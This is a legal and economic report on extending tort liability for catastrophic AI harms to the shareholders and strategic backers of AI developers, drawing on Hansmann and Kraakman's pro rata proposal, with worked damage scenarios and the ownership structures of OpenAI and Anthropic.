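# Making the shareholders and corporate backers of AI developers liable for catastrophic harm

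## Limited liability and who owns the AI developers

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but owe nothing more for the company's debts, including damages a court orders it to pay to people it has injured. A company that trains advanced AI models could cause harm that far exceeds the value of everything it owns, for example if one of its models helped someone build a biological weapon. The victims would then bear whatever losses the company could not pay for. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to make shareholders pay the rest, some applying to all shareholders and others only to those in control. Victims could also sue the technology companies that finance a developer for those companies' own conduct.

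Proposals to make shareholders liable for harm their companies cause are older than the AI industry. In 1991 the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman argued in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that there may be no persuasive reason to prefer limited liability for corporate torts (wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which the injured person can sue for damages). They had oil spills, toxic waste and dangerous products in mind. Limited liability had been the prevailing rule for more than a century, but damages claims could by then exceed the net worth of even very large corporations.

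The law treats a company as a person that owns property, signs contracts and answers lawsuits in its own name. Its shareholders have claims on its profits and can usually vote to elect a board of directors, which oversees the managers. A company that owns all or most of another company's shares is the parent, and the other company is its subsidiary. The law treats the two as separate persons, so the parent has the same protection from the subsidiary's debts as a small individual shareholder. A division, by contrast, is only part of a company, so its debts are the company's debts. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous-waste firms put their dangerous activities into separate subsidiaries to keep other assets out of victims' reach.

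### Victims and lenders

The usual defence of limited liability is that companies need it to raise capital cheaply. The rule does little injustice to lenders, because they choose to deal with the company and can set terms that reflect the risk. For example, the chip company Broadcom agreed in 2026 to accept up to $42 billion of notes from the AI developer Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period.

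Someone who dies in an epidemic is an involuntary creditor. The company owes them money, but they never agreed to extend it credit and had no chance to ask for collateral or a higher interest rate. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore keep limited liability for creditors with a contract and argue against it only for torts. The distinction can be unclear. A bank harmed by a malfunction in an AI model it bought is a customer with a contract, while the bank's depositors may have no contract with the developer.

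Bankruptcy law makes the victims' position worse. Secured creditors, who hold a claim on particular assets, collect first. Tort victims then share what remains with the ordinary creditors, in proportion to what each is owed. A company that raises more of its money by borrowing instead of selling shares leaves less for the people it injures.

### What a judgment-proof company takes into account

The economist Steven Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*, on which Hansmann and Kraakman build, explains how this affects a company's conduct. A company is judgment-proof when it has too few reachable assets to pay the damages a court may order. It therefore weighs a possible harm only up to the amount it can lose. A company with $10 million would lose the same $10 million whether an accident did $100 million of damage or $10 billion. It will buy the safety measures that make sense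 against a $10 million loss and skip others that would be worth their price against the full harm. Shavell's result holds under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, and he derived similar results for negligence, where it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, apply the same reasoning to AI. Tort law, they write, cannot give a company a financial reason to take proper care against harms so large that the damages would exceed its capitalization. Their remedy is to add safety regulation. Making owners pay is another answer to the same gap.

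Besides leading firms to spend too little on safety, limited liability draws too much money into dangerous industries, because owners can profit from an activity that is a loss for society as a whole when strangers bear part of the harm. Its effect on firm size is less certain. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a taxi company that may stay too small because each cab it adds is another asset that the victims of its other cabs can seize. A firm with a low chance of a catastrophe far beyond its value may instead grow too large, provided that the chance of an accident rises faster than output. Their example is Bhopal, the Indian city where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. AI developers look more like the chemical plant than the taxi company, though nobody has measured how their accident risk grows with scale.

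### No judgment, no shareholder liability

Shareholder liability is derivative, meaning it extends a judgment against the company to its owners. Shareholders therefore owe nothing unless the victim first wins against the developer and some of the damages go unpaid (the excess damages).

The ordinary obstacles to suing an AI developer therefore protect its owners as well. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe several, including that a victim has to trace the injury through the model to something the developer did. If a criminal misused the model, a court may decide that the developer could not have foreseen the misuse. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they find "enormous" liability unfair, which would defeat a claim in the cases where the owners' money is needed.

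A legislature can go further and rule out the judgment in advance. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced such a bill, SB 3444, in Illinois in February 2026, and Landes reported in *OpenAI Is Backing a Bill to Shield AI Companies* that OpenAI publicly supported it. Under the bill, formally titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it.

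If a developer with both documents on its website had carelessly released a model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen, the bill would have barred the victims from recovering for the developer's negligence. Its shareholders would have owed nothing either, even if Illinois had abolished limited liability the year before. The bill's shield would also have started far below the point where limited liability begins to matter, because a leading developer can pay $1 billion. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 was set to raise $81.3 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

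The bill would still have allowed two kinds of suit. Victims who could prove recklessness would still have had a claim against the developer, and a shareholder rule could have extended any resulting judgment to its shareholders. The shield also covered only developers, defined as people or organizations that had trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which the bill identified by computing power or cost. A cloud company that only rented out the chips would fall outside that definition, so the shield would not have stopped a suit over its own wrongdoing. A parent company that did the training itself would have been shielded.

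SB 3444 has not become law. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, the day of its last deadline, and the official record lists no vote on it (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois instead enacted a law that requires outside safety audits of large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the law, according to Zimmermann (*Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). State officials enforce it, and private individuals have no right to sue under it, according to the law firm McDermott (*Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

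### Developers inside a larger company

If a victim wins, how much the owners could add to the compensation depends on who they are. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta runs its AI work as a division. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which by June 2026 was presenting itself to stock-market investors as an AI-focused space company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

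Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX each have large businesses besides AI and also direct their AI developers. Under current law, someone with a judgment against Meta can collect from the company that earns its advertising revenue. For Alphabet and SpaceX, the outcome depends on which legal entity trained and released the model. If it was a thinly funded subsidiary, limited liability protects the parent's other assets, as it would any other shareholder's. If it was the main operating company, the claimant can already collect from the assets of the main business.

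Limited liability still protects the shareholders of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, some of whom have far more voting power than others. The founders of Alphabet and Meta, for example, hold shares with ten votes each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts Zuckerberg's and Musk's arrangements among the models for Anthropic's share structure.

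### Developers with outside backers

OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies with strategic investors, companies that own a stake in a developer and also do business with it. In both developers, the right to choose the board has been separated from ownership of the equity. The table uses figures from OpenAI's *Our structure*, which date from the company's October 2025 reorganization, and figures Lichtenberg took from Anthropic's filings for its November 2026 listing.

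| Developer | Holder | Share of equity | Say over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit) | 26% | Appoints every director and can replace them at any time |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | about 27% | No right to appoint directors |
| OpenAI | Staff, former staff and other investors | 47% | No right to appoint directors |
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% | None: non-voting shares |
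| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | None: non-voting shares |
| Anthropic | Founders' holding company | None from its one special share | 50.1% of the general vote, including on directors whom the Trust does not choose |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None from its one special share | Elects a majority of directors |
| Anthropic | All other shareholders | about 72% | Holders of ordinary voting shares split 49.9% of the general vote |

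The OpenAI percentages may have changed. Microsoft still reported a stake of approximately 27% in its accounts to the end of December 2025 (summarized by Game Industry Library, 2026), but any shares OpenAI has issued since would reduce every earlier holder's percentage. The Foundation's wealth is closely tied to OpenAI, which it controls. Its equity and share rights in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

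Anthropic separates voting power from economic stake even more sharply. Each of the seven founders personally owns about 240 million ordinary shares, but their majority of the votes comes from a single share that carries no claim on profits. That majority lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust, a body of outside trustees, also has power over the board but no economic stake through its share. Stockholders may be able to restructure or dissolve the Trust without the trustees' consent. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a presentation from before the listing, describes a failsafe that would let a supermajority do so.

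Shares are only part of Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into more shares, but only while its holding is at or below 12%. Full conversion would raise its holding to 23.6%. Until it converts the notes, Amazon is a lender for that part of its investment, which a rule charging shareholders in proportion to their shares would not count. Google had a similar option in its latest purchase. If buying all the shares would have taken it over a contractual ceiling, which Fortune (2026) put at 15%, the rest of the money would have gone into a note (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026).

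Google and Amazon also supply Anthropic with computing capacity. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's Claude models to their cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Rijo found that Google can tie a further $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, also rents computing power to Anthropic.

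Microsoft has similar ties to OpenAI. It had committed $13 billion to the company and paid $11.7 billion of that by the end of 2025, and it keeps rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, according to Chambers in *OpenAI restructures as public-benefit corporation and extends Microsoft partnership*. The Decoder noted that Microsoft reportedly had a claim to roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits before the reorganization. The two companies renegotiated their revenue sharing in 2025.

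Contracts like these can give an investor influence that its shares do not. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 employees threatened to quit, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes the reversal to the staff and to Microsoft's position as investor and supplier. The episode is good evidence that a strategic investor can help overturn a formal controller's decision in a crisis, but much weaker evidence that Microsoft directs how OpenAI tests its models, which is closer to what a court would ask after a disaster.

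### An invented developer

This report compares the rules in later sections using a hypothetical developer with a market value of $1 trillion. That is between the $852 billion that CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported for OpenAI in June 2026 and Anthropic's $1.5 trillion at its listing. A strategic investor worth $3 trillion owns 27% of the developer, a nonprofit owns 26%, and staff and other investors own the remaining 47%, the same split as OpenAI's in October 2025.

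This example assumes that victims of a disaster could recover $0.5 trillion from the developer, including insurance. The amount has to be well below the developer's market value, because the share price reflects profits that investors expect, and many of those would disappear if customers left. Victims would also compete for the money with other creditors, such as unpaid landlords and chip suppliers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases.

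If a court awarded $2 trillion, the victims would collect $500 billion, leaving $1.5 trillion in excess damages. Under present law, the strategic investor would lose at most its stake, which was worth $270 billion before the disaster, or 9% of the investor's total value. Removing limited liability would expose the other 91%. It would add much less from a nonprofit whose wealth is mainly shares in the failed developer because, as Hansmann and Kraakman point out, bankruptcy still limits what a shareholder can pay under unlimited liability.

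## Making shareholders pay in proportion to their holdings

Hansmann and Kraakman would abolish limited liability for torts at every company, from family firms to listed multinationals. The company would still pay first, out of its assets and insurance. Its shareholders would then owe the remaining damages in proportion to their holdings, a rule called pro rata liability. Someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the unpaid sum, even if other shareholders couldn't pay their portions.

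### Two ways to divide the bill

Partners in a partnership already face a harsher rule called joint and several liability, as do owners when a court disregards their company's separate legal status. Under this rule, victims can make any one owner pay everything. Hansmann and Kraakman compare it with the pro rata rule using the example of a hotel company, partly based on a real fire at the Dupont Plaza in San Juan. A wealthy investor owns 5% of the company, and two hoteliers with hardly any money own the other 95%. A fire causes damages that exceed the company's assets by $200 million. The investor could owe the whole $200 million under joint and several liability, but owes only $10 million under the pro rata rule. The hoteliers then owe the other $190 million, which they can't pay, so the victims don't receive it.

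The choice between joint and several liability and pro rata liability matters mainly when some owners can't pay. If they all could, an owner who had paid the full sum could recover the others' shares from them. Joint and several liability puts the shortfall on the rich investor, who then has a strong reason to check that the hotel is safe and insured. Pro rata liability leaves the shortfall with the victims, and owners can profit from that. For example, a wealthy investor might put up 40% of a company's capital and receive 50% of its shares. The extra 10 percentage points are partly a reward for being the only owner who could pay any damages, and partly a cut of what the two owners gain because the poorer one will never pay their half of any damages.

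Hansmann and Kraakman prefer proportional liability to joint and several liability because some companies' shares trade on stock markets. If all companies had only a handful of owners, they would find it hard to choose between the two rules. The law professor LoPucki points out in *Against Limited Liability* that under joint and several liability, someone who had invested a few hundred dollars could owe billions. Hansmann and Kraakman also want liability to cover both listed and private companies, because a private company's owners could otherwise escape it by selling some of the company's shares to the public.

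### Damages of $1 trillion, $5 trillion and $50 trillion

The hypothetical developer has a mix of owners similar to the hotel's. The developer's owners include a strategic investor worth $3 trillion and a nonprofit with few assets besides its shares. Victims can collect $0.5 trillion from the developer, and the shareholders owe the rest of the damages.

| Total damages | Excess damages | Strategic investor (27%) | Nonprofit (26%) | Staff and other investors (47%) |
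|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $135 billion | $130 billion | $235 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.215 trillion | $1.17 trillion | $2.115 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $49.5 trillion | $13.365 trillion | $12.87 trillion | $23.265 trillion |

In each case the strategic investor also loses its $270 billion stake, which leaves it worth $2.73 trillion. It could pay the first two bills but not the third. If it could raise only half its market value in cash, as the example assumes for the developer, it would have only about $1.37 trillion to pay the second bill of $1.215 trillion. Its money would run out once total damages reached between $5.6 trillion, if it could raise half its value, and $10.6 trillion, if it could raise all of it. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United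 States $16 trillion.

The nonprofit could pay almost nothing at any level, so after a $1 trillion disaster the victims would be about $130 billion short even if every other shareholder paid in full. Joint and several liability would close that gap, because the strategic investor would owe the entire $500 billion and could afford it. After a $5 trillion disaster, the investor would owe $4.5 trillion, and the victims could take everything it had, up to $2.73 trillion, which is more than twice its pro rata share.

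Under the same calculation, Amazon would owe 14.6% of Anthropic's excess damages and Google 13.4%, although neither can vote its shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would owe nothing, despite its power over the board.

Many shareholders are companies or funds. If one of them could not pay its portion, Hansmann and Kraakman would pass the liability through to its own investors. Shareholders of a parent company or mutual fund would owe what it could not pay. Limited partners, the outside investors in many venture capital funds, would also lose their protection from liability. Hansmann and Kraakman would not pass the liability beyond diversified pension funds, since doing so would make little practical difference. They see a better case for passing it on to employees who own their employer's shares through a stock ownership plan, because such plans are not diversified.

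After a $50 trillion disaster, the strategic investor would still owe about $10.6 trillion after selling all its assets. Someone with $10,000 of its shares would lose them and owe about $35,000 more. The nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody else would be liable for its $12.87 trillion.

Hansmann and Kraakman expected smaller sums. They guessed that excess damages would seldom exceed about five times a listed company's value. At that level, an investor with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000, a quarter of the portfolio. A large institution with 0.2% of its assets in the company would lose 1% of them. They argued that losses on that scale are serious but not far outside the market's ordinary swings.

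The worst case at the time fits the guess. The asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville put $1.7 billion, most of its value, into a trust for its victims. The trust ran out of money with an estimated $6 billion in claims unpaid, about three and a half times its initial funding. The $5 trillion disaster also fits, at 4.5 times the hypothetical developer's value.

A $50 trillion disaster would be 49.5 times the company's value. The investor with the $100,000 portfolio would owe $247,500, and the institution would lose about 10% of its assets. A fund that tracks the American stock market would probably have more than 1% of its money in a company worth $1 trillion, so it would lose about half its assets, not counting the disaster's effect on its other shares.

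### The case for limited liability

Hansmann and Kraakman set out to answer the economic defence of limited liability that Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) made in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*. In a large listed company, people with money can invest without knowing how to run the business, and people who can run it need not be rich. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that this division of labour depends on limited liability or something close to it. Most of their reasons rest on the assumption that, without limited liability, victims and lenders could pursue any shareholder for the whole debt.

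One reason for limited liability is that it lets investors reduce risk by diversifying. An investor with equal holdings in fifty companies loses 2% of the portfolio when one of them fails. If the investor could also lose their house and savings when any one of the fifty failed, owning more companies would add risk instead of reducing it. People would buy shares in only a few companies and watch them closely, and companies would have to pay more for capital. Managers would also turn down good but risky projects, because owners who could not spread their risk would want them to.

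Under pro rata liability for torts, the same investor would owe another 10% of the portfolio if excess damages came to five times the failed company's value. Spreading money over many companies would still be safer, despite that loss. But this conclusion depends on how large the excess damages are. If they came to 49.5 times the company's value, an investor with fifty equal holdings would lose everything because of one of them.

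Easterbrook and Fischel also argue that shares would no longer have one price. Victims would pursue the richest shareholders first, so a share would be worth less to a billionaire than to someone with few assets. The market price would then be a less reliable guide to what investors know about the company. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that under a pro rata rule each share carries the same expected cost for every buyer who can pay. A buyer who would go bankrupt before paying in full can ignore part of that cost and will therefore pay slightly more for the share. Hansmann and Kraakman consider this effect minor because so few shareholders would become insolvent, but that again assumes damages of no more than about five times the company's value. If investors feared a $50 trillion disaster, people with few assets could outbid wealthier buyers, and shares would gradually move to owners who could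 not pay the damages.

The pro rata rule also spares shareholders from having to monitor one another's wealth. Under joint and several liability they would have to, because each would owe more if the others could not pay. They would also have reason to object whenever a rich shareholder sold to a poor one. Under the pro rata rule, the strategic investor owes 27% whether the nonprofit is rich or bankrupt.

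The argument about takeovers is stronger. Easterbrook and Fischel value takeovers because managers who fear losing their jobs to a new owner work harder to keep the share price up. The buyer in a takeover is usually much richer than the sellers, so under joint and several liability it would take on more risk than they shed. Under pro rata liability it would take on only as much as they shed, but a large stake in a dangerous company would still be expensive to own. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that investors would buy fewer controlling stakes in such companies and that other shareholders would lose some of the supervision that large owners provide. They expect this loss to be small compared with the benefits. The loss would be smaller at OpenAI and Anthropic, because ordinary shareholders cannot elect a majority of either board and a hostile bidder could not replace the managers by buying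 shares. A more likely drawback is that a cloud company would hesitate to take a 27% stake.

Finally, Easterbrook and Fischel say that limited liability spares investors the expense of watching managers. Under a pro rata rule investors would watch more closely, as Hansmann and Kraakman want, and the extra attention would go to the danger the company poses to strangers. Managers may or may not change their behaviour in response.

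Most of this defence concerns lenders and suppliers, for whom Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability anyway. On tort victims, Easterbrook and Fischel concede that limited liability has "a real cost" but argue that insurance reduces it. Managers cannot spread their careers over many companies, so they want the company insured against claims that would bankrupt it, and the insurer charges more if the company is reckless. This defence is weakest for catastrophes, because Easterbrook and Fischel also say that insurance will exclude very large losses, and that a company facing such losses may find it cheaper to pay its managers extra for the risk of bankruptcy than to buy cover.

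### Whether passive shareholders deserve the bill

Schley (2020), in *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, objects to proportional shareholder liability on tort law grounds. Schley argues that courts should impose liability on whoever can best prevent the harm, rather than on whoever has the most money. Officers and directors decide how much capital and insurance a company has, so in Schley's view a shareholder should pay only if they controlled those decisions and failed to take reasonable care. Schley also criticizes Hansmann and Kraakman's suggestion that courts might award less when individuals would pay than when a parent company would.

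Hansmann and Kraakman reply that the point about control, if accepted, would excuse the company from paying at all. Suppose a company with $2 billion in net assets does $3 billion of damage. If shareholders should not pay the last $1 billion because they did not control the company, it is hard to see why they should bear the first $2 billion, which they already lose when their shares become worthless. Schley's objection is also weaker for a strategic investor than for someone with ten shares, because an investor that provides billions of dollars and most of the chips can bargain over insurance and safety before it invests.

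Schley also calls limited liability a "phantom problem", because there are so few examples of companies that failed to compensate their victims. One example is Johns-Manville, whose trust ran out of money after settling about 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. Many other cases may never show up as bankruptcies. If a company with $3 billion does $10 billion of damage, its victims may settle for $2.5 billion, because they could never collect more than $3 billion and might lose at trial. The company would then survive even though its victims were $7.5 billion short.

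### Fixing the liability date

Shares in a listed company change hands every day, so the law has to set a liability date. Whoever holds shares on that date owes the excess damages, even if they sell afterwards. Hansmann and Kraakman consider three possible dates and reject them all.

An occurrence rule would make people pay if they held shares when the tort happened. It is the hardest rule to evade, but often nobody can say when the tort happened. Asbestos, for example, injured people gradually over ten or twenty years, so a court would have to divide the damages among everyone who owned shares during that time. Anyone who had held shares, even for a day, would also remain at risk of liability for undiscovered torts.

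A judgment rule would charge whoever held the shares on the day the victims won their case. That date is easy to establish, but shareholders would have years to sell or even give their shares to people from whom nobody could collect.

A claims-made rule would charge whoever held the shares when the victims filed their claims. It sets a clear date and spares people who sold before anyone knew of the wrong. Its weakness is that shareholders can sell between the disaster and the lawsuit. News of the gas leak at Bhopal had spread around the world before lawyers filed the first claim, so shareholders had time to sell. Where claims build up slowly, as they did with asbestos, the first few could set off a rush to sell.

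Hansmann and Kraakman therefore propose what they call an information-based rule. The liability date would be the earliest of three moments:

- when the victims file their claims;
- when the company's management first becomes aware that, with high probability, such claims will follow;
- when the company dissolves without a successor that has agreed to take over its obligations.

Management could announce the liability date, perhaps with a court filing. It would have good reason to act quickly, because few people would buy the shares while a buyer might be taking on the liability. Hiding the problem could also breach securities law and management's duties to shareholders. If management said nothing or chose too late a date, the victims could ask a court to set one, and the court would resolve doubts in favour of the earliest plausible date. Once the date was set, new buyers could trade the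 shares without taking on the old claims, and the people who held them on that date would stay liable.

### A model trained in 2027 and misused in 2029

This problem is harder with AI developers because years can pass between the decisions that make a model dangerous and the harm it causes. Suppose a developer trains and releases a model in 2027. Its staff sell many of their shares in 2028, in a sale the company arranges or in a public offering. In 2029 a terrorist uses the model to start an epidemic. Investigators trace the epidemic to the model within two weeks, the victims sue three months later, and they win in 2033.

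| Rule | Liability date | Who owes the excess damages |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence, dated from the injuries | Outbreak, 2029 | Buyers from 2028 and anyone else who still held shares |
| Occurrence, dated from the careless release | 2027 | The original owners, including staff who sold in 2028 |
| Claims-made | First lawsuit, three months after the outbreak | Whoever held shares by then, after three months of selling |
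| Judgment | 2033 | Whoever held shares in 2033, perhaps people with no money |
| Information-based | Probably when investigators trace the outbreak to the model | Whoever held shares on that day |

A court would probably date the tort from the injuries, since negligence normally gives nobody a claim until someone is hurt. The staff who built the model and sold their shares in 2028 would then owe nothing under any of the rules. Hansmann and Kraakman's reasoning suggests that they would still lose money, because buyers in 2028 would know they might one day owe damages and would offer less for the shares. But buyers can only discount a risk they can judge, and an AI developer's staff know far more about its unreleased test results than the buyers do.

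An early warning would not necessarily move the liability date. If a safety test in 2027 found that the model could help someone make a pathogen, and management put the chance of a disaster at 5%, management still would not know that claims were highly probable, so the liability date would stay in 2029. If the developer instead learned, a week before the 2028 sale, that a customer had already used the model to make and release a pathogen, the liability date would come before the sale, and the sellers would owe the damages even though they no longer held the shares. The information-based rule therefore lets people take a gamble and sell before the harm occurs, though it catches those who sell while hiding a harm.

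Hansmann and Kraakman also see good reason to apply the whole scheme only to claims that victims file at least two years after a legislature adopts it, which would give shareholders time to diversify and companies time to buy insurance. Victims who sued an AI developer during those two years could not collect damages from its shareholders.

### Old shareholders, insurers and lenders

After the liability date, a company may have two groups of shareholders with opposite interests. The old shareholders owe the excess damages, while new ones can lose only what they paid for their shares. If the victims of a $5 trillion disaster offered to settle for everything the invented developer had, the old shareholders would accept, because losing at trial would cost them $4.5 trillion. The new shareholders would prefer a trial, because a settlement would leave them with nothing and the developer might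 win in court. New shareholders might also strip the company of assets, which would increase what the old ones had to pay.

Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore require management to protect the old shareholders, for example by buying retroactive insurance, which covers a loss that has already happened but whose final cost is uncertain. The best-known example followed a fire at an MGM hotel. Hansmann and Kraakman expect insurers to sell similar policies to the old shareholders themselves, who could pay a known premium instead of waiting years for a bill. If insurance were unavailable, a committee independent of management might have to negotiate the settlement.

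They admit that retroactive insurance is practical only if the expected claims are not large enough to bankrupt the company from the start. Claims from AI catastrophes would be too large. In 1990 a company could usually buy at most $400 million to $500 million of liability cover. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), companies now assemble no more than $20 billion of cover from several policies. The smallest of the three disasters above leaves excess damages of $500 billion, twenty-five times as much.

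Lenders and suppliers, by contrast, would do better than they do now. Ordinary creditors currently share a bankrupt company's assets with tort victims. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal, everyone with a contract would collect before the victims, unless the company and its creditors had agreed on a different order. The victims could still turn to the shareholders for whatever the company could not pay, which lenders could not do. Shareholders are also usually better placed than a small supplier to judge the risk of a disaster or to spread it. To avoid giving existing lenders a windfall, the new order would apply only to credit the company took on after the law changed.

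Victims gain from this exchange only if the shareholders can pay. For the invented developer, every dollar that went to a lender instead of a victim would add a dollar to the excess damages, and a nonprofit with no money would owe 26 cents of it. The strategic investor might even benefit if it also rented computing capacity to the developer, because it could collect its unpaid rent before the victims received anything from the company.

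LoPucki thinks the pro rata rule solves the problems of diversification and of shareholders having to watch one another, but he sees two new problems. Collecting from the owners of a large company might take hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, and limited liability laws in their own countries might protect foreign shareholders.

### Proposals written for AI companies

LoPucki lists AI among the new technologies that could cause ever larger disasters, but recent proposals specific to AI companies would draw compensation from sources other than shareholders. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Liability would be joint and several among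 all the frontier developers that contributed to the model, so if one had trained it and another had modified it, victims could collect the full amount from either.

The bill does not extend that liability to the developers' shareholders. It exempts passive investors and lenders unless they have day-to-day managerial authority over how a developer builds, tests or releases its models. It also exempts cloud providers that do not direct or materially shape that work. The invented developer's strategic investor would therefore normally owe nothing under the bill, however large the excess damages. But any claim on shareholders requires a judgment against the developer, and the bill would make that judgment easier to win. The bill also leaves other law in place, so a state could adopt a pro rata rule alongside it.

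Friedman proposes that if an AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier AI companies would together cover the rest. Each would pay according to how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The scheme is modeled on the state funds through which insurance companies cover the policies of an insurer that fails. Alphabet and Meta could owe money for a disaster at OpenAI, while a strategic investor with no frontier models of its own would pay nothing.

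Friedman hopes the companies would then watch one another and agree on safety practices and outside audits. Although rivals understand the technology better than most shareholders do, a shareholder can refuse to invest, and a large one can insist on seeing the results of safety tests before it does. A competitor would have to persuade the developer to share them.

A legislature might instead wait for a disaster and then pass a law that names the responsible company and removes its shareholders' limited liability. In the United States, such a law could violate the constitutional ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. It would also come too late to affect the decisions that led to the disaster, unless executives and investors had expected it. Hansmann and Kraakman oppose applying even their general rule retroactively, arguing that this would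 impose unexpected losses on small shareholders without giving anyone a better reason to take care.

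## How shareholders could escape proportional liability

Proportional liability pays victims only if the people who hold shares on the liability date have money and a court can reach it. Shareholders would have good reason to make sure one of those conditions isn't met. Hansmann and Kraakman thought such evasion was probably a more serious problem than the usual worries about raising capital. Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, responded that financial markets would move the risky shares to holders whom courts could not reach. Alexander (1992), in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens*, also responded to them, arguing that courts would lack jurisdiction over scattered shareholders and that procedural rules would keep victims from collecting even inside the United States.

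Under proportional liability, a company could no longer avoid damages by moving its AI training into a thinly funded subsidiary, which is the cheapest way to do so today. As the subsidiary's only shareholder, the company would owe all the excess damages. If it sold 5% of its shares in the subsidiary to the public, it would still owe 95% of them.

Individual owners could try to shield their other wealth by putting a house in a relative's name, paying more into a pension fund (which courts generally protect from tort judgments), or giving the shares to a trust for their children. Hansmann and Kraakman expect this mainly at companies with one or a few owners, because someone with 1% of their savings in a company has little reason to rearrange their finances around it. Founders and early staff of AI developers do have a reason, but much of their wealth is in the developer's own shares, which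 a disaster would wipe out anyway. Shielding the rest would therefore cost the victims little compared with the total damages. Courts can also undo transfers made after a disaster, and perhaps earlier ones if the owners already knew the danger was large.

### Holding notes instead of shares

A cloud partner could escape proportional liability more easily by becoming a lender, because lenders would keep limited liability. Suppose the hypothetical developer's strategic investor exchanged its 27% stake for $270 billion of notes that it could convert back into shares at any time. The investor would keep its chance of profit but hold no shares on the liability date.

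After a $1 trillion disaster, the investor would owe nothing instead of $135 billion. As a lender, it would also collect before tort victims and could take $270 billion of the developer's $500 billion, which would raise the excess damages from $500 billion to $770 billion. The remaining shareholders would own the whole company, so they would owe all $770 billion. The nonprofit's portion would be about $274 billion, almost none of which it could pay. Staff and other investors would owe about $496 billion, more than twice their earlier $235 billion, so they would have good reason to oppose the exchange.

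Hansmann and Kraakman would let courts treat such notes as shares. Tax courts already do something similar when the owners of a private company label their investment as debt to avoid tax on the company's profits. A milder remedy would leave the investor free of liability but repay its notes only after the victims had been paid. Convertible notes are a fairly easy case because they can become shares. If a court counted Amazon's notes as Anthropic shares, Amazon's portion of the excess damages would rise from 14.6% to 23.6%.

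Computing credits are harder to classify. A cloud company could supply $20 billion of computing time in return for a percentage of the developer's revenue over ten years, without owning shares or notes. The payments would rise with the developer's success, as both dividends and an ordinary supplier's royalties do. Microsoft's reported former claim on OpenAI's profits would have posed the same difficulty for a rule that counted only shares. A legislature could assign liability according to claims on profits, whatever the contract called them. A broader definition of such claims would cover more ordinary lenders and suppliers, and Hansmann and Kraakman warn that courts could undermine the legitimate uses of debt if they reclassified it often.

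### Owners with little to lose

In 1990, when oil companies were looking for ways to avoid liability for spills, a Texas trader named Kyle McAlister offered to own their oil while it was at sea, for a fee of at least 20 cents a barrel. He planned to sell his property in the United States and move his family to Switzerland to keep his assets away from American courts. Hansmann and Kraakman, who take the story from the *Wall Street Journal*, call such a person a high roller, meaning an owner who couldn't pay for a disaster and is willing to risk causing one.

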